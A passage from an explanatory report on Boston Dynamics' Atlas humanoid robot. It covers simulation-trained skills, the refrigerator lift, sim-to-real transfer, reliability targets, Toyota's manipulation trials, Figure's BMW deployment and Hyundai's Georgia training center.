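ZEST assumes flat ground that is not slippery. The researchers varied friction only moderately during training, changed the weight of body parts by up to 10 percent and gave the robot occasional pushes. They don't list slopes or stiff joints. The version CBS filmed apparently included more variations, so ZEST's results don't show how well those additions worked.

The researchers later tested a policy in harsher conditions than it had trained in. Unusual starting poses, strong pushes and changes in friction hurt its performance more than changes in weight did. Motor delays hurt it most, although it could handle short ones. A robot trained on slippery floors should cope better with an oily patch in a plant, but a policy without cameras would detect the patch only after the robot's foot started to slide.

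The researchers also did not test whether a policy could follow a movement it had not been trained on. A policy trained on jumping jacks may therefore need more training to do even a star jump.

### The fall during the duck walk

According to Xsens, the CBS segment follows the new skill from the simulation back to the real robot. Atlas fell when it tried to walk in a deep squat, known as a duck walk. Kuindersma told CBS that his team loved it when such things happened, because a fall is often "an opportunity to understand something we didn't know about the system".

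The coverage does not explain why Atlas fell or how it had learned the duck walk. Squatting alone is probably not the difficulty, since a deep squat was the easiest segment in ZEST's simulated tests. But in a duck walk, one sharply bent leg has to carry the whole body while the other swings forward close to the floor.

An error in the simulator could also cause a fall like this. The ZEST researchers found that the maximum torque of Atlas's ankles depends on the joint's angle. A simulator with a fixed torque limit could be accurate for ordinary walking but wrong for a deep squat. Engineers might discover the error only when the physical robot failed.

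Kuindersma's reaction makes sense for a laboratory, where engineers can learn from a fall and nobody is in the way. The Robot Report noted that the fall also raised safety concerns. A 200-pound robot that topples in a warehouse could injure a worker, and work around it would have to stop while someone investigated.

### From athletic skills to factory work

Cartwheels and dances are good tests of Atlas's body, which factory work also depends on. They require the robot to control its momentum, absorb impacts and support itself on different parts of its body. CBS News reports that Atlas can also get up from the floor using only its feet, which would be useful after a fall. The speed of training also matters for factory work, if engineers can turn a new recording into a working movement within a day.

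But a dance doesn't require precise hand placement. If Atlas's arm were 70 centimeters long and its shoulder were off by 3.3 degrees, the average joint error in the walking test, its hand would be about 4 centimeters from its intended position. That is twice the error that Boston Dynamics says can make a part jam or fall. Errors in the other joints might add to this or cancel some of it. Engineers could train a policy to place the hands more precisely, but the published results do not show that ZEST can do this.

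Xsens, which sells motion-capture suits, argues that motion capture will let factories introduce new workflows faster, but the recordings alone are not enough. A suit can record how a worker bends and lifts a roof rack, but not where the rack was or how firmly the worker gripped it. If the next rack is 20 centimeters to the left, a robot that follows the recording exactly will miss it. Other software has to find the rack and adapt the movement, and the policy has to be trained to handle the rack's weight, as Boston Dynamics later trained Atlas to handle a refrigerator.

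A finished policy can be copied to many robots quickly, but six hours of practice at jumping jacks is a poor guide to how long a production job would take to teach. Jumping jacks don't involve identifying parts, searching containers or following a set order. TechRadar nonetheless suggested that this method could train a whole fleet to operate a new production line in an afternoon.

Boston Dynamics has continued to use athletic movements to test its hardware and training. In November 2026 it showed an Atlas with wheels instead of feet jumping, spinning 360 degrees and landing, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). Engineers had used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the movements, and the physical robot completed the jump on its first attempt. This is impressive evidence that the simulation was accurate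 for this movement, because the engineers had no failed jumps on the real robot to help them correct it, but the evidence comes from a single jump. Boston Dynamics says the wheeled robot is a research platform that it will not sell.

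## Lifting a refrigerator after practice in simulation

On May 18, 2026, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas lifting a mini-fridge, which required it to control a load as well as its own body, unlike the jumping jacks. Atlas squatted, picked up the fridge with both arms, carried it to a table and turned its torso 180 degrees to put it down, and an engineer then took out a drink.

TechRadar's *We have not seen the limits of what Atlas can do* (2026) described the robot as the product version of Atlas, but Kim's *Atlas Lifts and Carries a Refrigerator with Both Arms* (2026) described it as still a development model. Its grippers were an older design that Boston Dynamics had used for a year and a half. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explained the training on the company's blog and called the lift a benchmark for awkward, heavy loads that usually take two people.

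### From an animation to a working lift

The training had five stages, starting with a reference movement for Atlas to follow. The engineers made a simple animation of this movement because an operator in a headset could not have demonstrated the turn at the waist.

Next they rewarded the policy for staying close to the reference, as with the athletic movements, and for keeping the fridge in the grippers at the right position and angle. Without the second reward, a simulated robot could have scored well by making the lifting motions while the fridge stayed on the floor. The simulator also pushed and pulled on both the robot and the fridge, so the policy had to learn to keep going when disturbed.

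In the third stage, simulated robots practiced in parallel for millions of hours in total, according to Boston Dynamics. At real speed, 4,000 robots would take more than ten days to complete each million hours. The whole project took a few weeks, so the company probably used more simulated robots or ran them faster. The total may also include practice by earlier versions of the policy.

The engineers then tested the policy on the physical robot, and in the fifth stage they used the results to adjust the training and try again. TechRadar wrote that Atlas performed the task perfectly by the time the program ran on the real hardware. Rodriguez and colleagues placed more emphasis on revision, writing that "simulation will only take you so far". They did not report how many rounds the lift needed. Developing it took longer than the one day the company is aiming for with new tasks.

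### Why cameras and fingertips are not enough

A full fridge looks the same as an empty one, so Atlas cannot judge from camera images how hard to lift. Once Atlas holds the fridge against its chest, the fridge may also block its view of its hands and the floor.

If Atlas held a 45 kg fridge by pressing one hand against each side, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each hand would have to press with about 440 newtons, equal to the fridge's entire weight, and the thin side panels might bend. If the forearms and chest take some of the load, the hands can press less. Benjamin Stephens, who helps lead the work on Atlas's controls, said the idea was to "put your whole body into it", as TechRadar reported. Boston Dynamics' *How does Atlas learn inside the lab* also describes the robot bracing itself and using more than its hands.

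 Boston Dynamics' *How does Atlas learn inside the lab* likewise describes the robot bracing itself and using more than its hands.

Rodriguez and colleagues see this as a weakness of the leading methods for training robots from demonstrations. They wrote that such robots rely too much on constant camera feedback, touch things mostly with their fingers, and handle mainly light objects. Much of that criticism also applies to the network Boston Dynamics trained with Toyota Research Institute, which chooses its movements from camera images.

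### Sensing the load through the joints

The fridge policy instead estimates the load from proprioception. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its athletic policies each joint's angle and speed, along with the policy's previous command. Boston Dynamics has not listed the fridge policy's inputs, but the ones used in *ZEST* would reveal a good deal about a load.

A load of mass m, held a distance d in front of a joint, turns that joint with a torque of

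torque = m · g · d

where g is 9.81 meters per second squared. At 40 centimeters from the hips, a 23 kg fridge produces about 90 newton-meters and a 45 kg fridge about 177. Treat the hips as one joint whose controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newton-meters per radian, an invented but convenient figure. The lighter fridge would then pull the hips about 5 degrees away from the commanded angle, and the heavier one about 10 degrees. A policy that compares its command with the measured angle can respond to the difference without ever calculating a weight in kilograms.

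The torque at one joint is not enough to tell how heavy a fridge is, because 20 kg held 45 centimeters away produces the same torque as 30 kg held 30 centimeters away. The difference matters when Atlas turns, because resistance to turning grows with the square of the distance. If each fridge's mass were concentrated at a single point, the lighter one would take 50 percent more torque to swing around at the same rate. The knees can help distinguish the two cases because they support 10 kg more with the heavier fridge.

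The robot's grip and the way the fridge settles also affect the joints. If the fridge slides down through the arms, the load on the arms drops and they move without a new command. If it settles leaning left, the left arm sags more than the right. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the policy learned to adapt to both, and to changes in the fridge's location and the feet's grip on the floor.

Atlas can detect an object through proprioception only after touching it, so a factory robot would still need cameras for tasks such as avoiding a box in its path or finding the table.

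### What the sim-to-real gap is

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on the physical robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this the performance gap and write it as

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here π is the policy and J is its average score, which can be its success rate. If a policy completed 98 percent of lifts in simulation and 90 percent on the robot, the gap would be 8 percentage points.

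They use "reality gap" for the physical differences that cause it. The table applies some of the causes they list to the fridge.

| Cause | Common simplification in simulators | Possible effect on the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid objects touch at a few points | Panels bend or slip where Atlas hugs the fridge |
| Motors | The commanded torque arrives at once | The arms tighten slightly too late |
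| Battery | Voltage stays constant | Less torque is available at the hardest moment |
| Sensors | Errors are small and random | A steady drift makes Atlas misjudge its lean |
| Heat and wear | Parts never change | A lift that worked in the morning fails later |

Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse, because training favors whatever earns a high score in the simulator. If the simulator overestimates the friction between the forearms and the fridge, a loose hug may score as well as a tight one, even though the fridge would slide out of the real robot's arms.

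Engineers can reduce the errors by measuring the robot and correcting the simulator, but a perfect copy would take an impractical amount of computing. It is also unnecessary, because a policy that tolerates a simulator's inaccuracies can still transfer well, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out.

### How domain randomization works

Domain randomization trains a policy to tolerate differences between the simulation and the real world. Before each simulated attempt, the software randomly picks new values for uncertain quantities from ranges the engineers set. In the fridge task, these quantities included the fridge's weight, the floor's friction and the strength of the robot's motors. One simulated robot might get a 53-pound fridge and a slippery floor, while another gets a 68-pound fridge and slightly weak motors.

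If ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for one such set of values, training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

A policy that practiced only with a 60-pound fridge could memorize one lean and amount of force. When the weight varies from 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), any fixed lean would be wrong most of the time. The policy scores better if it uses the joint readings to adjust, so varying the weight also helps train it to sense the load.

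Sleiman and colleagues kept their variations moderate because too much variation can make a policy overly cautious or aggressive. For example, a policy trained for ice and a 150-pound load might squat low and move slowly even with a light fridge on a dry floor. Some researchers start with narrow ranges and have the software widen them as the policy succeeds.

Randomization also covers only what the simulator contains. If the simulated fridge has no door, varying its weight does not prepare Atlas for a door that swings open.

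### The lift of more than 100 pounds

The fridge in the video weighed about 50 pounds, at the bottom of the training range. In laboratory tests, Atlas moved a loaded fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kg), which is at least 43 percent heavier than the heaviest fridge in training and about half the robot's own weight.

The extra weight makes balancing harder. If the fridge's center of mass is 40 centimeters in front of a 90 kg robot's, a 32 kg fridge moves the combined center of mass forward about 10.5 centimeters. A 45 kg fridge moves it about 13.3 centimeters, so Atlas has to lean back further than it did in training or hold the fridge closer.

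The engineers had also filled the fridge unevenly with assorted objects from the laboratory, which could shift. If 10 pounds of contents slid 30 centimeters while Atlas carried a 100-pound fridge, the fridge's center of mass would move 3 centimeters. No fixed plan could allow for that, so the result is good evidence that the policy was adjusting to the load.

The 100-pound lift may have been closer to what the robot had practiced than the difference in weight implies. When the simulator pulled down on a 70-pound fridge, the robot briefly had to support more than 70 pounds. A 30-pound pull would have made the load much like that of a 100-pound fridge for that moment. Practicing with weakened motors would have had a similar effect. Boston Dynamics has not published how hard the simulator pulled or how much it weakened the motors.

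Whether a policy works outside its training range also depends on which condition changes. Sleiman and colleagues trained the smaller G1 humanoid to climb boxes between 70 and 80 centimeters high. It could then climb onto a 55-centimeter box, climb down from a 95-centimeter one, and climb the standard box with an extra 2 kg on its torso. But it sometimes failed when it started too far from its expected position. Similarly, a policy that copes with extra weight may still fail if the fridge is somewhere unexpected.

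Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that Atlas learned to move the fridge "very consistently", but they did not say how many attempts it made at either weight. Its success rate is therefore unclear, and the heavy lift may have come after several failures.

One heavy lift also doesn't show that Atlas could do such work all day. Its maximum load is 110 pounds (50 kg), but it is rated for 30 kg in repeated lifting, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. The filmed fridge was within that rating, but the laboratory one exceeded it by about 50 percent.

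### A robot that is easier to simulate

Boston Dynamics attributes part of its success to the design of the product robot. On the research Atlas, some motors drive the knees and ankles through linkages (sets of connected rods). These keep heavy motors closer to the body, but the rods form closed loops that are slow to simulate exactly, so Sleiman and colleagues used approximations. Updating just the motors' effective inertia as the joints moved slowed the simulation by about 20 percent, so they used a fixed value calculated for a typical pose.

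They tested how much the linkages matter on the G1, which has them at the waist and ankles. They trained one set of policies in a simulator that accounted for the linkages and another in a simulator that ignored them, keeping the rest of the training the same. Both sets did about equally well in simulation. On the physical robot, the first set reliably performed a cartwheel, a table-tennis routine and a climb down from a box, while the second consistently failed at all three.

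The product version of Atlas uses only two types of actuator for its body, both rotary. Rodriguez and colleagues say these are much easier to represent in simulation. In a webinar, Boston Dynamics engineers said that most of the robot's structure is simple pieces connecting one actuator to the next, and mentioned about 10 actuators of one type and 13 of the other. Earlier robots had different actuators in different places, and each needed its own model.

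The two arms are identical, as are the two legs, so engineers can reuse a model of one limb for the other. They also collect data on the same two types of motor from many joints at once. But a mistake in the model of one type affects every joint that uses it. Rodriguez told Koetsier that the new robot was almost ten times less complex than the previous Atlas, with far fewer unique parts.

Boston Dynamics says it ran no cables across Atlas's joints for reasons of reliability, cost and unlimited rotation, but the design probably helps simulation too. Cables resist bending, and their resistance changes with the joint's angle and the cables' age, so engineers would have to measure it or leave it out of the simulation.

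These choices make the robot easier to model, but not the fridge, the floor or the contact between them. Randomization has to cover much of that uncertainty, and a factory would add many more objects and surfaces.

### How small the gap has become

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that a behavior that looks good in simulation generally looks good on the robot, but that it "may not ever be possible to completely close this gap" between the two. Both can be true because a policy can transfer well most of the time and still fail in rare conditions that the simulator models incorrectly. General agreement between simulation and robot is very useful in a laboratory, where engineers can discard bad ideas before they risk a robot. Factory operators also need to know how often the failures occur.

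The company has not published a measurement of the gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a suitable measure, the correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and on the physical robot. Engineers could usually rely on simulation to identify the better policy if the correlation were near 1, but would learn little from comparing policies there if it were near 0. The correlation would still have to be reported with the success rates, because policies can rank in the same order in both places and all do worse on the robot.

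The wheeled Atlas of November 2026 provides some further support for the company's claim. Andy Wu, the controls engineer who trained it, attached scooter wheels to the ankles and changed the simulated robot to match, modeling each wheel as an ankle that could spin continuously. The physical robot then performed the movements with "surprising accuracy", according to a Robot Report article quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). The Korea Times reported that training also produced a technique Wu did not expect, in which Atlas rolled on its wheels during a sideways dash. The model still worked after this large change to the feet, which suggests that the rest of it was accurate. But the wheeled robot was not carrying a load, so the test provides little evidence about contact with heavy objects.

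Wu next wants to study how the policy responds when an actuator fails. If a hip motor stopped while Atlas was holding a 45 kg fridge, both could fall. Engineers cannot test this repeatedly on real robots without breaking them, so they would have to rely heavily on simulation for one of the cases where an error would be most dangerous.

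## Measuring reliability: the 99.9 percent target and Toyota's trials

At CES in January 2026, Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, said Atlas had to be "99.9% reliable" to work in Hyundai's Georgia plant. He said the AI was "not quite there yet, but it's very promising". Business Insider published his remarks in *Boston Dynamics CEO says his humanoid robot will need to be able...*, an interview that DigitalToday dates to January 9. Boston Dynamics has not published success rates for the refrigerator lift, Spot Workshop or the roof-rack trial.

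### What 99.9 percent could mean

Playter did not define the 99.9 percent figure. It could be the share of single actions that succeed, the share of whole tasks that succeed, or the share of working time that the robot is running.

Suppose Atlas sorts one part a minute, and each part takes 20 small steps, such as finding the container, closing the fingers and lining the part up with its slot. It would handle 480 parts in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how often Atlas could fail under each definition.

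| 99.9 percent of what | Failure allowed in one shift |
|---|---|
| Steps | About 10 failed steps, which would spoil about 2 percent of the parts |
| Parts | Half a part on average, or about one failure every two shifts |
| Working time | About 29 seconds of stoppage |

Counting steps makes the target about 20 times easier to meet than counting parts. A target for working time would not cover mistakes, since a robot can run all day while putting parts in the wrong slots.

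The difference between steps and parts comes from multiplication. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

p^n

If Atlas succeeded at each step 99 percent of the time, it would complete all 20 steps only about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). To get 99.9 percent of parts right, it could fail on only about one step in 20,000. If its steps stayed at 99 percent, it could still reach that target by catching and fixing about 199 of every 200 errors.

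One failed part every two shifts may be tolerable if somebody notices it at once. A dropped part is easy to see, but a wrong part in the dolly may go unnoticed until it reaches the assembly line. Errors also add up across a fleet, and Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). If each robot sorted one part a minute with 99.9 percent reliability, together they would get about 12,000 parts wrong per shift.

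### How long a test would take

As with the roof racks, a short run of successes would prove little. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.999^n chance of completing n attempts without failing, which drops to 5 percent at about 3,000 attempts. Boston Dynamics would therefore need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. With one failure, it would need about 4,700 attempts.

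The robot would also have to be more reliable than the target requires to have a good chance of passing. A robot that failed on average once in 1,000 attempts would pass the 3,000-attempt test 5 percent of the time. One that failed on average once in 10,000 would pass about 74 percent of the time.

At one part a minute, 3,000 attempts take 50 hours. Playter also told Business Insider that a factory has hundreds of tasks, which keep changing, and that Atlas must be able to take on a new one "in a day or two". On a single robot, the test alone would take longer than that. Ten robots could finish it in five hours, but a test that short might miss problems that appear only in different light or with the next delivery of parts. The Georgia training center, which Lee reported was in full operation by September, could spread such tests over weeks.

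Simulation could supply thousands of attempts much sooner, but an error in the simulator could easily hide a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

### Toyota's blind trials

The closest controlled evidence comes from Toyota Research Institute, Boston Dynamics' partner on the Atlas network. In its 2025 paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the institute tested whether learning many tasks first makes a robot better at each one.

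The researchers used pairs of table-mounted Franka robot arms with simple grippers. They trained large behavior models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Toyota collected about 545 of those hours, mostly by having people steer the arms, and the rest came from public datasets from other robots.

They compared three kinds of policy. A single-task policy learned one task from scratch. A pretrained model learned from the whole collection and received no further training. A fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one and trained further on demonstrations of the specific task.

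The evaluators in the real-world tests did not know which policy was controlling the arms. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran the policies in random order. Between runs, they put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. These steps prevented easier arrangements, changes in lighting and the evaluators' hopes from favoring one policy. Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each set of conditions. The paper analyzes 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

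Other staff then rechecked about 27 percent of the real attempts and found a discrepancy of 2.3 percent in the success scores. That is accurate enough to compare policies that succeed about half the time. But this discrepancy is 23 times the failure rate Playter's target allows, so a factory could not verify 99.9 percent reliability by having people watch the robot and score each attempt.

### Success rates on two short tasks

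The paper gives exact success rates for two short tasks, putting a kiwi in the center of a table and turning a mug the right way up. The researchers had 49 demonstrations of the first and 490 of the second.

| Task | Policy | Success rate on the real arms | Success rate with the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi | Single-task | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi | Pretrained | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi | Fine-tuned | 82% | 70% |
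| Mug | Single-task | 84% | 46% |
| Mug | Pretrained | 56% | 28% |
| Mug | Fine-tuned | 88% | 50% |

All of these are far below 99.9 percent, but they do not show the best such models can do. The researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50 percent, because two policies that nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model clearly helped with the kiwi, where there were few demonstrations. With the mug, the fine-tuned model succeeded 44 times out of 50 and the single-task policy 42 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the project page for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 50 attempts generally leave an uncertainty range 20 to 30 percentage points wide. The fine-tuned model's true success rate with the kiwi could plausibly be from about 69 to 91 percent.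 Even 50 successes out of 50 would show only that the failure rate was probably below 6 percent.

The last column matters most for a factory. On the real arms, the evaluators stopped an attempt only when the robot succeeded, did something dangerous or made no progress for a while, so a robot could fumble, try again and still score a success. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the same attempts, the fine-tuned model's score with the mug fell from 88 to 50 percent. An assembly line also limits time, so any success rate for Atlas should state the time allowed.

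The pretrained model often failed by doing the wrong task, such as moving another object instead of the kiwi. In parts sequencing, this mistake would mean delivering the wrong part. Fine-tuning reduced the problem, but it produces a separate specialist for each task. If Atlas needed a specialist for each of a hundred jobs, Boston Dynamics would have to test a hundred policies.

### Longer tasks and partial success

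The researchers also tried five long tasks that were not in the pretraining data, including setting a breakfast tray and slicing an apple. The task closest to car assembly was fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. The robot had to hold the wheel down with one arm, place the rotor and a lockring with the other, and then tighten the ring with a tool. The policies learned this task from 533 demonstrations.

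For these tasks, the paper reports both success and task completion, which is the share of milestones the robot reached. The rotor task had 13 milestones, so a robot that reached 12 would score 92 percent for completion, although a mechanic would still have to finish the job. A robot with a 95 percent chance of reaching each milestone would install the rotor only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

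The fine-tuned models did better on average by both measures. Their lead was statistically clear on four of the five tasks for task completion, but on only two for full success. The fine-tuned model sometimes finished the breakfast tray, which the single-task policy never did.

### Fewer demonstrations for each new task

Pretraining's clearest practical benefit was reducing the data needed for new tasks. The researchers concluded that a fine-tuned model could match a single-task policy with a fifth to a third of the demonstrations. On the breakfast task, a model fine-tuned on 15 percent of the 229 demonstrations, or about 34, did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

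Needing fewer demonstrations matters for Playter's goal of training Atlas on a new task in a day or two. If a job would otherwise need 500 two-minute demonstrations, the saving would cut the recording time from nearly 17 hours to between three and six. But the single-task policy used for comparison on the breakfast task never completed it, so a policy that beats it with 34 demonstrations is still far from ready for work. Eliminating the last few failures to reach 99.9 percent reliability may take much more data than achieving the first successes.

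### Changed conditions

The researchers next tested the model under changed conditions. In simulation, they altered the lighting, the camera positions, and the colors and textures of objects. With the real arms, they ran some tasks at a robot station where they had recorded no demonstrations of those tasks. In other tests, they added clutter and objects that were not in the model's training data.

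Success rates fell on most tasks when conditions changed, but pretraining reduced the drop. In simulation, the fine-tuned model clearly beat the single-task policy on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. On the real arms, it was clearly better in two of five comparisons under changed conditions.

These tests probably understate how much a change in conditions can lower a robot's success rate. The researchers had informally tried many kinds of change and avoided those that made most attempts fail, because the policies would then have been hard to compare. That was sensible for their purpose, but a factory cannot exclude the conditions in which its robots fail most often.

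Some failures came from details of the training data. In simulation, one fine-tuned model did not move in 89 of 200 attempts at turning a cup upside down. The researchers traced this stalling to recordings that began with the arms standing still. After the trials, they also found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. In a smaller simulated test, correcting the error made little difference under normal conditions but improved the pretrained model's performance under changed ones.

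A factory could introduce a fault of this kind without noticing when it retrains a policy. Training also involves chance, so two networks trained on the same data can perform differently, and Toyota's error ranges do not include that variation. A run of 3,000 successes would therefore be evidence only for the version of the policy that achieved it, and Boston Dynamics would need new evidence after retraining.

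### More data, but no clear gain on familiar tasks

A follow-up study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of arms to find out which additional data help. It compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones, drawing on about 4,000 hours of robot recordings and videos of people, and 50 million image-text pairs.

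Their best model succeeded in 72.6 percent of attempts at simulated tasks it had not practiced, though it had seen the objects and surroundings before. When the real arms had to follow written instructions phrased like speech, such as to pick up one object and place it next to another, average task completion was 69.4 percent. That figure includes partial credit for unfinished attempts, so the robot may have fully carried out a smaller share of the instructions.

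Image-and-text data and recordings from other types of robot helped the robots cope with new tasks, new wording and changed surroundings. But none of the additional data made a statistically significant difference on tasks the robots had already practiced. This matters for factory work, where a robot repeats a known job thousands of times. It suggests that broader training will make Atlas easier to teach without necessarily making it reliable at what it has learned. However, the study could have missed a small improvement, and a robot that already succeeds 99 percent of the time needs a gain of less than one percentage point to reach the 99.9 percent target.

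### From table-mounted arms to Atlas

The benefit Toyota found from pretraining may also apply to Atlas, because the two systems are similar. Toyota's models and the Atlas network both predict 1.6 seconds of actions at a time, and the Atlas network learned partly from Toyota's recordings. Toyota's warning about small tests applies to any robot.

The success rates themselves do not apply to Atlas. Toyota's arms stood on fixed bases, and staff recalibrated the cameras every week. When Atlas walks to a shelf and stops 2 centimeters from where it did in the demonstrations, its hands and head cameras all start 2 centimeters off, and the policy has to correct for this. Reaching also shifts the robot's weight, so a movement that would be harmless for a fixed arm could make Atlas lose its balance. Boston Dynamics lists coordinating the whole body and keeping its balance when something unexpected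 happens among the abilities a useful humanoid needs.

Atlas's network also has more to control. It outputs 45 numbers per action by the count given earlier, compared with 20 for Toyota's two arms. The robot's hands have several moving fingers, while Toyota's arms had simple grippers. Toyota's stations had wrist cameras, which give a close view of an object during a grasp, while the published Atlas policy used cameras in the robot's head.

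With these additional demands, each part of the system has to meet a higher target. If the handling succeeded 99.9 percent of the time and Atlas kept its balance 99.9 percent of the time, both would succeed in only 99.8 percent of attempts.

Some differences favor Atlas. Toyota varied the starting positions to make its tasks hard, but Hyundai can keep containers in fixed places and collect far more demonstrations of a single job. Atlas can also step to one side for a better view. The Toyota trials therefore do not show whether Atlas will do better or worse than 82 or 88 percent on a given task. Boston Dynamics would have to run similar trials on Atlas to find out.

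### What Figure published about its robots at BMW

In April 2026, Toyota released the results of individual trials in a public dataset, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*, so outsiders can count the successes themselves. A company selling robots is unlikely to publish that much, so the American humanoid maker Figure is a more realistic comparison. Its November 2025 report, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, covers the Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina.

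The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. It had to place each part to within 5 millimeters. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two robots took part in the 11-month project. The table compares Figure's targets with its published results.

| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | None given | More than 1,250 hours |
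| Parts loaded | None given | More than 90,000 |
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | None |
| Accuracy | All three parts correct in more than 99% of cycles per shift | None |
| Human interventions | Zero per shift | None |
| Hardware failures | None given | "Minimal", with the forearm failing most often |

Figure reported these numbers itself. BMW Group also says the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, although it gives the period as ten months. BMW is Figure's partner in the project, so its statement is not independent confirmation.

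The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84. The running time could include waiting for the line, so the robots may still have met the requirement while loading. Figure would have to publish the measured cycle times to settle this.

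The accuracy target is also looser than Playter's, if he meant whole tasks. Over 30,000 cycles, a 99 percent success rate would allow 300 failures, while 99.9 percent would allow 30. Without the number of failures or interventions, readers cannot tell whether the robots met either standard.

Even so, Figure disclosed more about this work than Boston Dynamics did about its October 2025 trial. It defined success, gave the required speed, counted the parts and named the component that failed most often. It also said it had redesigned the wrist electronics in its next robot, Figure 03, to remove a circuit board and moving cables. Problems like these tend to emerge only after many hours of work, so a short demonstration would probably miss them.

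A closer comparison with Atlas may soon be possible, because BMW Group plans to use Figure 03 for parts sequencing, the same kind of work Hyundai has chosen as Atlas's first job.

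## Training at the Georgia center in 2026

Hyundai's Georgia plant now has a separate center where Atlas practices parts sequencing, the first job planned for it. The Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on September 22, according to Lee. The center imitates a production area, so a robot that drops a part there does not delay car production.

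When Boston Dynamics launched the product version of Atlas in January, it mentioned a "completed deployment" at Hyundai the year before and a fleet due to ship to RMAC in 2026. The completed deployment was probably the roof-rack trial of October 2025. If so, the trial was over by January, and regular training in Georgia began only with RMAC.

### What Atlas practices

Lee reported that Atlas is learning to prepare materials for the plant's logistics as well as to sequence parts. Trainers teleoperate the robots, according to *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A picture of Atlas carrying a part at RMAC may therefore show what a trainer can do with the robot rather than what it has learned.

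The most detailed footage of the center is promotional, so the same caution applies. Boston Dynamics made the film with Hyundai Motor Group and Bloomberg Media Studio and released it on September 30. The Korea Daily describes car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches arranged much as in a factory. In one scene, Atlas bends at the waist in front of a car, grips a wheel and tire with both arms and lifts them. In another, two Atlas robots move around the same vehicle while researchers stand beside them and watch monitors.

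Sharing a space makes the work harder because one robot can block the other's view of a shelf or take the part the other was about to pick up. A policy trained only on recordings of one robot working alone would have no examples of either problem. The Korea Daily did not report whether the two robots were coordinating their own movements or trainers were steering them.

Hyundai plans to move RMAC into a new building on the same site in 2027, about ten times the size of the current one. More space would let more trainers record at once. If ten trainers each recorded five usable hours a day, they would need 11 working days to match the 545 hours that Toyota Research Institute collected for its table-mounted arms. The reports on RMAC do not include the number of robots or trainers there.

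### From the factory back to the center

Hyundai Motor Group's *CES 2026* describes a plan for RMAC and Hyundai's factories to improve the robots in a continuous cycle. Robots train at the center, staff check their performance, and the robots then work in a plant. Data from that work returns to the center for retraining.

If a supplier started wrapping roof racks in shiny film and Atlas began to miss them, the robot's cameras and joint sensors would record the failed grasps. Trainers at RMAC could wrap some racks in the same film and demonstrate good grasps, and engineers could add those recordings to the training data. Before the new policy went to the plant, they would have to test it on the wrapped racks and on every older job.

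Boston Dynamics advertises that once one Atlas learns a task, the whole fleet can have it immediately. Performance on older jobs therefore matters, because if retraining made the policy slightly worse at one of them, every robot that received the update would get worse at it on the same day. A cautious plant would try each new version on a few robots first.

Hyundai cannot yet run the full cycle because Atlas is not due on the line until 2028. Until then, RMAC has no failures from regular production to learn from. Hyundai wants Atlas to be reliable before it enters the plant, but some of the data needed to make it reliable can only be collected there. Short trials can supply part of that data. 설 (2026) reports in *공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*, on the South Korean news site iNews24, that Hyundai is also using data from its Singapore factory to prepare Atlas for its working environment.

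Later, failures may become too rare to provide enough training data. A single robot that met the 99.9 percent target could take weeks to produce a few dozen failures, while a thousand robots would produce about 480 in one shift. The training cycle should therefore work much better with a large fleet, but Hyundai is unlikely to build one unless the first robots do well without that extra data.

### Targets and results

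Company statements about Atlas often mix plans with achievements. The table separates them, as of early December 2026.

| Subject | Target | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training center | Open in 2026, about ten times larger from 2027 | Pilot operation in June, full operation in September |
| Teaching a new task | Under a day for most tasks | No training times from RMAC |
| Parts sequencing | Hyundai's Georgia plant from 2028, Kia's Georgia plant from 2029 | Practice at RMAC |
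| Component assembly | By 2030 | No assembly results |
| Size of the fleet | More than 25,000 robots | No number for the robots at RMAC |
| Robot production | Capacity of 30,000 a year by 2028 | Factory still planned in September |

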